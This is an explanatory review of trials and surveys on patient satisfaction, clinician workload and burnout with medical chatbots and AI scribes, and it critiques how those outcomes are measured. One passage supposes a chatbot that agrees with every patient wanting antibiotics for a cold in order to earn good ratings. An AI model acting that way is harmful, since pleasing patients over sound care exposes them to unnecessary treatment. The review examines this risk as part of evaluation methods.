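The trial of Mo, an LLM-based assistant, shows two common problems with satisfaction scores. In 2024 the French health insurer Alan added Mo to a service in which members chat with a doctor. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 926 conversations over three weeks. The service offered Mo to 474 patients, and the other 452 chatted only with doctors. A doctor reviewed each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and joined at the end to confirm or add to the advice. The control group received Alan's existing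 service, so the trial compared AI with usual care.

Patients in the Mo group gave an average satisfaction score of 4.58 out of 5, against 4.42 in the control group. They also found the information slightly clearer (3.73 against 3.62 out of 4). Both differences were statistically significant. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for trust and empathy.

The control group in the study by Lizée's team was already so satisfied that even a perfect service could have raised the score by only 0.58 points. This ceiling effect makes it hard to tell a good service from an excellent one. It also leaves few bad ratings to learn from. The team found only eight ratings below 3 and no pattern in them. Two services that really differ can also get the same score because of a ceiling effect. When satisfaction scores are identical in both arms, as in the trial at Penda Health, an evaluator should check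 how many patients gave the top score before concluding that the AI made no difference.

The larger problem is non-response. Only 24 percent of the control group and 17 percent of the Mo group rated their conversation. Respondents averaged 4.42 in the control group and 4.58 in the Mo group. If non-respondents would have averaged 4.42 in the control group and 4.39 in the Mo group, the overall averages would be equal (0.17 × 4.58 + 0.83 × 4.39 ≈ 4.42). A difference of 0.03 points among non-respondents would therefore cancel the Mo group's advantage. Lizée and colleagues found no significant demographic differences between respondents and non-respondents, but acknowledge that other differences could be related to satisfaction. Patients who disliked being offered a chatbot might have closed the app without rating the conversation.

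Even if the gain is real, its source is unclear. Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and the doctors in 4.8, so patients may have been rating speed. They also had a doctor's attention at the end, which may have raised their ratings. The result supports a fast, closely supervised assistant and should not be applied to a chatbot working alone.

### AI at the reception desk

Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, avoided most non-response by asking patients for ratings on the spot. Their trial had 2,164 participants at a hospital in Shenzhen, China. In one group, patients spoke to a chatbot that answered aloud, and a nurse stepped in when an alert system flagged its answer. In the other group, patients spoke to a nurse face to face. The nurses switched between the groups every four hours, which reduced the chance that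 one group had friendlier nurses.

Patients rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.91 out of 5 with the chatbot and nurse together and 3.39 with nurses alone. The gap was about three times as large as in the Mo trial, partly because the nurses' scores left more room for improvement. Many patients at busy Chinese reception desks get very short answers. For example, in recordings the team made beforehand, one patient asked when to take vitamins, and the nurse replied that it was on the prescription.

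The team also measured what happened in the conversations, which does not depend on patients' opinions. Patients had to repeat a question in 3.2 percent of conversations with the chatbot and 14.4 percent of those with nurses, and negative emotion appeared in 2.4 percent and 7.8 percent, respectively. These figures support the satisfaction result, since having to ask twice makes the experience worse.

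A panel then scored the quality of the answers without knowing who had given them. The chatbot group scored much higher on completeness (4.37 against 3.42) and empathy (4.14 against 3.27), but its answers were no more accurate (4.18 against 4.23) and did not differ significantly in safety. Patients were thus more satisfied with answers that were more complete and empathetic but not more correct. Such answers are still an improvement for someone who is lost in a hospital. However, a third of the questions were administrative, such as where to print an invoice, so the result is little evidence about satisfaction with medical care.

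A courteous answer can also be dangerous. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples of poor answers, a parent says that a wheezing child is suddenly having difficulty breathing. The chatbot sympathises, gives directions to the children's department on the third floor, and mentions the emergency department only at the end. The panel gave this answer the lowest possible safety score, but a parent who didn't know that the child needed emergency care might have been satisfied with it.

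### Google's visit-preparation trial

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison of patients' and clinicians' judgements. The authors, who work at Google Research, built a chatbot that prepares people for a medical appointment in five steps: it asks about the visit and the patient's health, explains what is likely to happen, answers health questions, suggests topics to raise, and writes a summary.

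The trial ran in the Google Health app in the United States from November 2025 to May 2026. The researchers randomly assigned users to a standard version of the new chatbot, a concise version, or a control chatbot. They combined the standard and concise versions in the main analysis because the results were similar. All three chatbots used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their hidden instructions. The control chatbot was instructed to answer health questions without giving medical advice and to keep a summary, but was given no guidance on how to prepare someone for a visit.

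Of the 5,960 people who entered the trial, 802 had a conversation that was included in the analysis, and survey answers were available for 460 conversations. Users rated five items on a five-point scale immediately after the chat. The table shows the share who gave a 4 or 5.

| What users rated | Visit-preparation chatbot | Control chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
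| Confidence in knowing what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Confidence in making the most of the visit | 81.4% | 69.6% |
| Satisfaction with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Likelihood of using it again | 76.6% | 65.8% |

All five differences were statistically significant, but the size of the differences is uncertain because only 79 of the 460 surveys came from the control group. A standard calculation from the published percentages gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0 to 24 percentage points for the gain in satisfaction and 5 to 29 points for the gain in preparedness. The groups also differed in the visits they were preparing for, with specialist appointments making up 35.2 percent of conversations with the new chatbot and 22.7 percent of those with the control. The gains in satisfaction, preparedness and knowing what to ask remained after the researchers adjusted for this and other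 differences between the groups.

The trial shows that better instructions make the same model more helpful. Because both groups used a chatbot, it can't show whether either chatbot is better than usual care, which for most people means preparing alone or not at all, or better than a printed list of questions to ask the doctor. Tan and colleagues note that such lists have long been known to increase the number of questions patients ask.

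The ratings also came before the appointment. Someone can feel well prepared at home and then find that the doctor has only ten minutes and wants to discuss something else. The team sent another survey after 14 days, but only 59 respondents had seen a clinician by then, 13 of them from the control group. Among these respondents, 71.7 percent of those who had used the new chatbot had raised the topics it suggested, compared with 69.2 percent in the control group. With so few people, these results are compatible with a large benefit or none.

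### Patients and clinicians rate the same conversations

Tan and colleagues also had three primary-care doctors review 272 completed conversations without knowing the trial's design or which chatbot had produced each one. The doctors rated each step for safety, appropriateness and completeness, and rated how well the suggested topics and the summary fitted the patient. They rated the new chatbot complete at every step in 67.2 percent of conversations, compared with 50.6 percent for the control. Safety and appropriateness ratings were high for both chatbots and did not differ significantly.

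The researchers then compared doctors' and patients' ratings of the same conversations and found no significant correlation between any survey question and any clinical rating. They concluded that satisfaction "is not a proxy for clinical quality".

The team tested whether each correlation was larger than 0.3, a threshold they had chosen in advance as the lower limit of a moderate association, so this finding does not mean the correlation is zero. A true correlation of 0.2 would fail that test, and the data do not rule one out. A correlation would also look weaker than it is because each conversation went to only one doctor, so a strict or lenient reviewer adds noise, and because most ratings were near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. Every summary in this comparison got the maximum score for safety, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation for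 that rating.

The practical conclusion holds despite these objections. Even with a correlation of 0.3, patients' ratings would account for only about 9 percent of the variation in clinicians' ratings (0.3 squared). An evaluator who used satisfaction to find clinically weak conversations would miss most of them.

Patients and doctors could rate the same conversation differently because they notice different things. A patient preparing for an appointment about chest pain can tell whether the chatbot was clear and addressed their worry, but probably can't tell that it left out a question about family history. A doctor who reads the transcript will notice the omission, but may not see that the patient came away calmer.

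On average, though, patients and doctors both preferred the new chatbot. Average satisfaction can therefore be higher for the better tool, even if satisfaction ratings can't be used to tell which of two conversations was better. It might also be higher for a worse but more charming tool, so an evaluator needs the clinical review to know whether the preferred tool is the better one.

Two smaller studies also found that clinicians and lay readers rate AI text differently. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that members of the public were most satisfied with AI answers to cardiology questions, while clinicians rated endocrinology answers highest for quality and empathy. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han and colleagues, 2026), parents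 of children with heart disease and pediatric cardiologists rated AI summaries of intensive-care notes. The parents' average helpfulness scores were between 3.25 and 3.36 out of 4, compared with 2.97 for the cardiologists. Han and colleagues warn that evaluations by clinicians alone may underestimate how much such summaries help families. However, the parents were reading about other people's children, and a parent whose own child was in intensive care might react differently.

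### Satisfaction with the chatbot and with the visit

Patients can like a chatbot and then be less satisfied with their doctor. *Directional AI Advice* provides the best evidence of this, from a randomised experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. A random half of the same doctors' patients had access to a chatbot before the visit, and the rest received usual care.

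Patients with access to the chatbot reported lower overall satisfaction with the visit, found communication with the doctor less smooth, and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Several of these estimates are imprecise because the surveys covered far fewer people than the hospital records did. Only 17 percent of the patients offered the chatbot used it. If it affected only those users, the effect on them must have been about six times the average difference between the groups.

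The doctors, by contrast, reported that patients who had used the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly and were easier to talk to, though less compliant. An evaluator who surveyed only doctors would have concluded that communication had improved.

The chatbot's advice could explain the patients' reaction. It nearly always attached warnings to antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicines, and a patient who has just read about a drug's side effects may trust the doctor less for prescribing it. Among patients without access to the chatbot, 87 percent left with a prescription, and access reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points. If the prescriptions avoided were unnecessary, care improved even though satisfaction fell.

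*Directional AI Advice* contrasts this result with trials in which AI worked on the hospital's side, including the reception-desk trial and the trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and eases communication. Patients were more satisfied in both. Satisfaction seems to depend on whether the AI passes information to the clinician or gives the patient an independent opinion, though the trials differ in many other ways.

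### When patients choose whether to use AI

*Use of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Conversational Agents to Improve Patient Experience* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a much more favourable result from a non-randomised survey. The researchers used a commercial online panel to question 394 adults in China who had visited a major public hospital in the previous two weeks. Some 209 of them said they had used a chatbot that took their history before the consultation. All respondents rated 19 aspects of the visit from 1 to 5.

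Chatbot users gave their patient experience an average score of 4.15 and non-users 3.76, a gap of 0.39 points. Adjusting for factors such as age, income and health reduced the gap to 0.298. The researchers divided this by the overall average of 3.97 and reported that the chatbot improved patient experience by 7.51 percent.

The percentage is arithmetically correct, but the study can't show that the chatbot caused the improvement, because patients chose whether to use it. Users were healthier to begin with (28.2 percent rated their health as very good, compared with 13.5 percent of non-users). In the same analysis, people in very good health scored their visit 0.520 points higher than people in fair health, a larger difference than the one between users and non-users. Users also saw senior doctors more often (41.1 percent compared with 29.2 percent).

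The researchers had asked about health and the doctor's seniority, so they could adjust for both. They had no data on digital skills or attitudes to technology, which they acknowledge might influence who used the chatbot. The hospital is another likely confounder. Hospitals that offer these chatbots are mostly in big, wealthy cities, so users may have been rating better hospitals.

Chatbot users gave higher scores on all 19 items, including the protection of their privacy (4.22 against 3.87). A chatbot that asks about symptoms has no obvious way to make a doctor more careful with private information, which suggests that something other than the chatbot affected the scores. Users may have been people who give higher ratings, or who had a good visit for other reasons. An evaluator can test for this by including a question that the AI should not affect. If the scores differ on that question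 too, the groups probably differed from the start.

This study and *Directional AI Advice* both concern chatbots used before hospital visits in China. The randomised experiment found lower satisfaction, while the survey found higher scores. Differences between the chatbots may explain some of this, because the one in the survey sent the doctor a summary. But when patients choose whether to use the tool, a gap of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that it works.

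### Do satisfied patients get better care?

A trial can show that AI makes patients more satisfied without showing that they are better off. Long before chatbots, health researchers were arguing about whether satisfaction is a sign of benefit.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed 51,946 American adults who had answered five CAHPS questions about their care over the past year. It compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for health, chronic disease, insurance and earlier spending. The most satisfied patients were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department, but they had 12 percent higher odds of a hospital admission and 8.8 percent higher total spending. Among 36,428 people with data on deaths, the most satisfied were also 26 percent more likely to die during follow-up (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 53 percent).

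Fenton's team suggested that doctors who want to please patients may agree to unnecessary drugs and tests, which sometimes do harm. The association between higher satisfaction and death became stronger when the team excluded the sickest people. This makes it less likely that the association arose because very ill people get more attention and are grateful for it.

Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *BMJ Open*, where their review of 55 studies found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care across many diseases and settings. For example, patients who reported good communication were more likely to follow their treatment. But most of this evidence was also observational, and in some studies patients reported both their experience and their health. A person who feels well may rate everything higher, as in the survey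 by Li and colleagues, who cite this review in support of measuring patient experience.

Critics of Fenton's study focused on what it measured. Manary, Boulding and colleagues argued in *The Patient Experience and Health Outcomes* (2013) that ratings are informative when they concern a particular visit and patients give them soon afterwards. Fenton's team had instead used ratings of all care over a year to predict deaths that could occur several years later.

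Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) used the same national survey in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, but separated deaths that good medical care could have prevented from those it could not. If satisfied patients die because doctors give them harmful treatment, the association between satisfaction and death should appear in preventable deaths. It was significant only for deaths that medical care could not have prevented and for all deaths together. More than half of the respondents also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking within a year. Of the five questions, only the one about whether the doctor spent enough time was significantly associated with death, which fits the idea that doctors spend longer with dying patients.

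This reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that satisfaction is dangerous, but it does not show that satisfaction is a good proxy for quality. Fenton's mechanism is still plausible in particular cases. For example, a chatbot that agrees with every patient who wants antibiotics for a cold would probably get good ratings. The studies in Doyle's review mostly concern patients' reports of communication and coordination, which are harder to improve by giving patients whatever they ask for. This is a reason to ask about experience rather than satisfaction in a trial of AI.

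### Telling patients that AI wrote the message

Satisfaction also depends on whether patients know they are dealing with AI. Nearly all the studies that compare the empathy of AI and clinicians hid the use of AI from the raters, according to the review *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*. Their results may not hold in clinics that disclose it to patients.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, separated the effect of a reply's text from the effect of its stated author. The participants were 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Each read a patient's message and a reply written by either a doctor or GPT-3.5, on topics ranging from a repeat prescription to a possible cancer on a scan. The researchers randomly labelled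 the reply as written by a doctor, labelled it as written by AI, or gave no author, regardless of who had written it.

Patients rated their satisfaction with AI-written replies 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale than with doctor-written ones. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as doctor-written, and by 0.09 points compared with giving no label. The effect of the label did not depend significantly on who actually wrote the reply or on how serious the topic was.

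Since the two effects appear to be independent, they can be added: an honestly labeled AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labeled doctor's reply (0.30 minus 0.13). Disclosure therefore removed a little under half of the AI's advantage in this experiment. It lowered satisfaction only slightly, as at least 78 percent of answers indicated satisfaction under every label.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, found a similar pattern when 1,454 American adults rated answers to medical questions from an online forum. The table shows the average empathy scores out of 5.

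| Real author | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The answer's text again mattered more than its author label. But Ruben and colleagues excluded people who could not correctly identify the supposed author, and the final groups were uneven, with 978 people who believed a physician had written the answer and 476 who believed a chatbot had. If people who doubted the chatbot label were more likely to fail this check, the exclusions could have distorted the label's measured effect.

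Research outside patient messages also finds that people respond more favorably to text they believe a human wrote. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants placed the most trust in AI-written health information with a human label and the least in human-written information with an AI label. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, in which identical AI replies seemed more empathic when people believed a human had written them. Those nine studies concerned emotional support, not medical care.

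The label can also affect the doctor's reputation. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults who judged descriptions of doctors were less willing to make an appointment with a doctor who used AI, even if only for administration (3.32 against 3.61 on the rating scale). A survey of only the people who came to the clinic would miss anyone who stayed away for this reason.

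Nearly everyone in these experiments was imagining a situation or judging someone else's message. Real patients have a relationship with their doctor, and may feel deceived if they learn later that AI wrote a message about their cancer. The Duke experiment dates from late 2023, and attitudes may have changed as AI has become familiar. Cavalier and colleagues expected the effect of the label to shrink over time. They argued that patients have a right to know who wrote a message, regardless of how disclosure affects satisfaction.

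A trial that hid the AI would therefore produce a satisfaction score that does not apply to care in which the AI is disclosed. Patients in the Mo trial and the reception-desk trial knew when they were dealing with AI, so those results already include the effect of disclosure. A health system can still choose how to word the disclosure. Cavalier and colleagues asked participants to rank five disclosure statements. The most popular, with 33 percent of first choices, named the doctor as the author "with the support of automated tools". That wording is accurate only if the doctor checks and edits the draft.

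## Clinician satisfaction, burnout and resilience

Patients' ratings are a poor guide to how clinicians are doing. In the *Directional AI Advice* experiment, for example, patients and clinicians disagreed about whether the chatbot had made communication easier. The fourth aim therefore needs its own measures, and evaluators often confuse four things. Satisfaction is how much a clinician likes a tool. Workload is how demanding a task feels. Burnout builds up over months in a job, and resilience is a clinician's capacity to withstand and recover from strain. A doctor can like a tool that doesn't reduce burnout, and can also report less burnout after getting a tool they dislike, as happened in one 2026 trial.

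Most of the good evidence is about AI scribes, which record a visit and draft the clinical note. Because they don't take part in the conversation, they are a borderline case of AI clinical dialogue. Trials of scribes show what can happen when AI takes over some of a clinician's writing, but they are much weaker evidence about chatbots that interview patients or models that advise during a visit.

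### Scoring the four measures

| What it measures | Instrument | What clinicians answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | System Usability Scale | Whether they agree with ten statements about the tool, such as that it is easy to use | 0 to 100, higher is better |
| Satisfaction | Net Promoter Score | How likely they are to recommend the tool, from 0 to 10 | −100 to 100, higher is better |
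| Workload | NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance | Six ratings, usually from 0 to 100 and then averaged; higher is worse |
| Burnout | Maslach Burnout Inventory | How often they have each of 22 feelings about work, from never (0) to every day (6) | Exhaustion 0 to 54, detachment 0 to 30, accomplishment 0 to 48 |
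| Burnout | Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index | 16 items on fulfilment, exhaustion and disengagement from other people | An average from 0 to 4 for each |
| Resilience | Connor-Davidson Resilience Scale | How true 25 statements about coping were in the past month, from 0 to 4 | 0 to 100, higher is better |

The Net Promoter Score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. If 20 of 100 clinicians give a 9 or 10 and 42 give a 6 or less, the score is −22. Answers of 7 or 8 fall in neither group, though many doctors would consider 8 a good mark.

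Whether clinicians like a tool is the easiest of the four to measure, and researchers can measure it before the tool reaches a clinic. In *PCP-Bot* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged summaries that a chatbot wrote after interviewing people playing patients. They rated the summaries' usefulness at about 4 out of 5 but considered the chatbot only moderately useful overall. The chatbot had not yet affected anyone's working day, so these ratings reflect only the physicians' opinions of it.

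Medical studies often replace the full NASA-TLX with a four-item version, the Physician Task Load. A doctor who rates mental demand at 70, physical demand at 10, time pressure at 80 and effort at 60 scores 220 out of 400. The full NASA-TLX is scored out of 100, so results from the two scales are easy to confuse. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* and concluded that AI scribes cut workload by 24 to 40 points, well above the 10 points that count as a meaningful change. But the 40 seems to come from a trial that used the 400-point scale. If so, it equals 10 points on a 100-point scale, which only just reaches the threshold.

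The Maslach inventory scores exhaustion, detachment and sense of effectiveness separately because a clinician can be exhausted and still feel effective. Researchers often classify clinicians as burned out if they score at least 27 for exhaustion or at least 10 for detachment. None of the 21 studies used the full inventory, although it is the best-validated measure of burnout. Five used the Stanford index, which defines burnout as an average score of at least 1.33 across exhaustion and disengagement, and some used a single question. Studies therefore define "burnout prevalence" differently.

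Cut-offs can also mislead within a study. A doctor whose Stanford score falls from 3.5 to 1.5 still counts as burned out, but one whose score falls from 1.35 to 1.30 does not. Evaluators should report the average change as well as the share above the cut-off.

### How AI could reduce strain or add to it

The usual argument for AI starts with the time clinicians spend on paperwork. Gong and colleagues cite an observational study in which physicians spent 49.2 percent of the office day on records and desk work and 27 percent face to face with patients, then worked on records for another hour or two in the evening. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes documentation as a driver of burnout that can also leave clinicians less able to connect with patients. AI can draft notes and replies to messages. A chatbot could answer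 some questions before patients send them to the clinic, and one that takes the history could help patients prepare for seeing the doctor.

Less typing may also change the visit. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time nine clinicians in Singapore during 169 consultations. With a scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes per patient instead of 5.3, and clinicians made eye contact 77.1 percent of the time instead of 69.6 percent. The consultations were not significantly shorter.

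However, someone has to check what the AI writes, which Gong and colleagues call the verification burden. They draw on Bainbridge's earlier argument about the "ironies of automation", that automating a job can leave people with the harder job of monitoring it. Checking is harder when the text is fluent because errors are easy to miss. None of the 21 studies measured the verification burden, so we don't know how much of the saved effort goes into checking. AI scribes may also give other people more to read. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians spent modestly less time on notes, but the notes got longer.

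AI that gives advice may be more tiring than AI that drafts text. In one pediatric emergency department in Gong's review, workload scores on the NASA-TLX rose from 43 to 57 after the hospital introduced an AI model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model that interrupts a doctor during a consultation could also increase workload, though one that comments only on serious errors might not.

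Employers may also fill the time AI saves with more work. If a pre-visit chatbot lets a doctor see more patients per shift, a result that the PreA trial measured, the doctor may finish the day just as tired. Questionnaires about a single task would miss this.

Responsibility is another source of strain, since a doctor who signs an AI-written message is answerable for its mistakes. A survey of Chinese physicians, *Generative AI Use, Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Risk, and Physician Burnout and Fulfillment* (2026), found no significant association between how often they used generative AI and how exhausted they were. But each additional point of perceived risk was associated with 0.27 more points of exhaustion after adjustment for other factors. Exhausted doctors may see more risk in everything, so this doesn't show that worry about AI exhausts them.

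Clinicians who stop writing notes or taking histories may get worse at both. Gong and colleagues think that studies would have to follow clinicians for more than 12 months to detect a loss of skill, but the main trials lasted two to six months.

### Randomised trials of AI scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial of 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). From November 2024 to January 2025, one group had the scribe DAX Copilot, another had Nabla, and a third had usual care. Physicians with access to a scribe used it in only about a third of their visits.

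The main outcome was time spent writing notes, which the record system logged automatically. It fell by 9.5 percent with Nabla compared with usual care, but did not change significantly with DAX. DAX did slightly better on the questionnaires. The table shows the differences from usual care, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | DAX | Nabla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
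| Task load, out of 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, from 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Physicians with DAX felt less burdened without saving measurable time. Perhaps editing a draft is less tiring than writing from memory, even if it takes as long. But the physicians knew which group they were in, and people who have just received a promising tool may answer more positively. The researchers said the burnout results need confirmation in larger multicentre trials. The physicians also reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors.

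In the longer trial, Afshar and Baumann studied 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of Wisconsin for 24 weeks. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually got the scribe but three randomly chosen groups started at different times. Those still waiting served as the comparison group. Participants had to be willing to use the software. They completed 99.7 percent of the surveys, so non-response is not a concern.

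Gong and colleagues found that the average burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5 (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). The share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1 to 35.4 percent. Afshar and Baumann found no sign that the effect varied over time, which is mildly reassuring because an effect caused by initial enthusiasm for a new tool should fade.

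The trial also measured professional fulfilment, which is closer to the joy and meaning in work that Sikka and colleagues proposed as the fourth aim. The share of clinicians with high fulfilment rose from 25.8 to 41.5 percent, but Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the average score rose only modestly and that the change was not statistically significant. The trial therefore did not establish that the scribe made work more rewarding, although it did make work less exhausting.

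Participants in Wisconsin at first seemed to work significantly less outside working hours. After the investigators removed the top 3 percent of observations, many of them data-processing artefacts, the saving was 0.19 hours (about 11 minutes) a day and no longer significant. The saving in note-writing time persisted, at about 20 minutes a day.

Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, randomised the order in which 160 clinicians at Duke used two scribes, and analysed surveys from 136 of them. Satisfaction with their workflow rose by 2.51 points on a seven-point scale with the product they clearly preferred and by 1.91 with the other. Personal and work-related burnout fell with both, with no meaningful difference between them. The trial had no comparison group working without a scribe, so it can't show that the scribes caused the fall in burnout.

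### Studies without a comparison group

The most striking burnout figures come from studies that surveyed volunteers before and after they got a scribe. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), burnout among 263 clinicians in six US health systems fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent in 30 days. A larger study in Gong's review enrolled 1,430 clinicians, but its reported fall from 50.6 to 29.4 percent after 42 days covers only the 265 people at one of its two centres who answered both surveys.

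Clinicians who volunteer during a bad month will often feel better the next month anyway, and those who dislike the software are probably less likely to answer a second survey about it. Both effects make the software look more beneficial than it is.

Gong and colleagues combined these two studies with a third before-and-after study and found that, on average, the odds of burnout roughly halved with a scribe (odds ratio 0.47, 95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). Their prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in a new setting, ran from 0.06 to 3.82, so the odds of burnout at a clinic that adopts a scribe could fall by 94 percent or nearly quadruple. The interval is this wide mostly because there are only three studies. The reviewers rated their certainty about burnout as low.

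### Time saved and burden felt

Record systems log clinicians' activity, so researchers can check claims about time without surveying them. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues used these logs to study 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom had received access to a scribe, at five American academic centres. They compared the change among these adopters with that among other clinicians over the same period.

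For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians who adopted AI scribes spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation, about 10 percent less, but only 13.4 fewer minutes on the record system overall. Their after-hours work did not change significantly (3.1 minutes less, with a confidence interval from 6.8 less to 0.5 more). They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. According to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, the researchers suggested that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other tasks, such as checking documentation or answering messages. Most adopters had chosen to have a scribe, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and burnout was not one of the study's outcomes.

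Simulations show much larger time savings than real-world use. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026), a scribe cut documentation time in simulated encounters by 69.1 percent. In practice, clinicians use scribes in only some of their visits and have other work to do in the record.

Clinicians also overestimate the savings. In a pilot at one medical group, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), most clinicians said they saved hours each week outside clinic. The logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week, and only among the heaviest users. The survey and the logs covered slightly different things, which may explain some of the gap. The clinicians also reported a lighter note-writing workload, but burnout did not change significantly.

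The measures diverged more sharply in a 2026 trial than in any of these studies. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes the trial, in which Chin and colleagues randomly assigned 284 outpatient clinicians to usual care or to a tool that summarises a patient's record. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Over 90 days, clinicians interacted with only 14.2 percent of its summaries, and their use fell by half between the first month and the third. Its Net Promoter Score was −22, and 57.1 percent of users raised concerns about inaccuracy or other limitations.

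Clinicians mostly ignored the tool, yet their task load fell by 27.4 points out of 400 and their work exhaustion by 0.24 points. These changes were close to those in the UCLA scribe trial.

Yesil Science concludes that the tool helped but that clinicians abandoned it because they didn't trust it. That could be right, since a summary might be a great relief in the few cases where a patient's record is very long. Alternatively, clinicians may report less strain because their employer gave them something new, or those in the control group may feel worse because they missed out. If so, the same effects could explain part of the benefit in the scribe trials. A trial could test this by giving the control group a different new tool. It could also count resignations and sick leave, which depend less on how people feel when they fill in a survey.

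### Replies drafted by AI

Drafted replies are closer to AI clinical dialogue than scribes are, but there is much less evidence about their effect on clinicians. Early studies tested only whether the drafts were usable. In *Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record*, Baxter, Longhurst and colleagues (2024) pasted 50 hostile or unhappy patient messages into GPT-3.5, a long-obsolete model. Without further instructions, it wrote nearly three times as much as the care team had, and in one draft it suggested that an angry patient contact the state medical board. The researchers did not measure workload.

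Gong and colleagues found only one study of drafted replies that measured workload or burnout with a validated questionnaire. In that study, by Garcia and colleagues (2024), 162 physicians had access to GPT-4 drafts for five weeks. Their task load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3, and their exhaustion score fell by 0.33 points, about as much as with DAX in the UCLA trial. But the study had no control group, and about 30 percent of the physicians did not answer the follow-up survey. The adoption rate was only 20 percent, so, as with the record summaries, physicians reported a large benefit from a tool they seldom used.

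Longhurst, who helped introduce AI-drafted replies at UC San Diego Health, said in *The reality of generative AI in the clinic*, a podcast episode with Lee and Murray, that he had been wrong to expect them to save time. He estimated that a busy primary-care clinician gets about 30 messages a day and spends about 30 seconds on each reply, with or without AI. The replies became two to three times longer and more empathetic, and physicians said the work took less mental effort.

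His figures also show why large time savings were unlikely. Thirty replies at 30 seconds each take 15 minutes a day, so even a tool that halved the time would save less than eight minutes. Clinicians at UC San Diego could edit the draft or start with a blank message, but they had no button to send the draft unread, so using a draft always required some checking. If drafted replies help clinicians, the benefit probably comes from not having to find the words, especially for an upset patient. Longhurst was describing his own programme to an executive at Microsoft, which helped to build the tool, and confirming the effect would require a randomised trial.

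### What is known about resilience

None of the 21 studies in Gong's review used a resilience scale, and the 2026 trials at Duke and of the record-summary tool didn't report using one either. Gong and colleagues searched for studies of workload and burnout, so they could have missed a study that measured only resilience. The main trials measured burnout over weeks or months, but a fall in burnout is not evidence of greater resilience, because a lighter workload can reduce burnout without making clinicians more resilient.

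It is therefore unknown whether clinicians who use AI cope better or worse when work gets hard, or whether the relief would last through a winter with twice as many patients. A clinician who has relied on drafts for a year might have more energy left for a crisis, or might be out of practice when the software fails. Researchers would have to follow clinicians through such a period and measure how far their scores worsen and how quickly they recover. A single resilience questionnaire after two months, such as the Connor-Davidson scale, would not be enough, because it measures coping in general, including after illness or hardship, and software that writes notes is unlikely to change that quickly.

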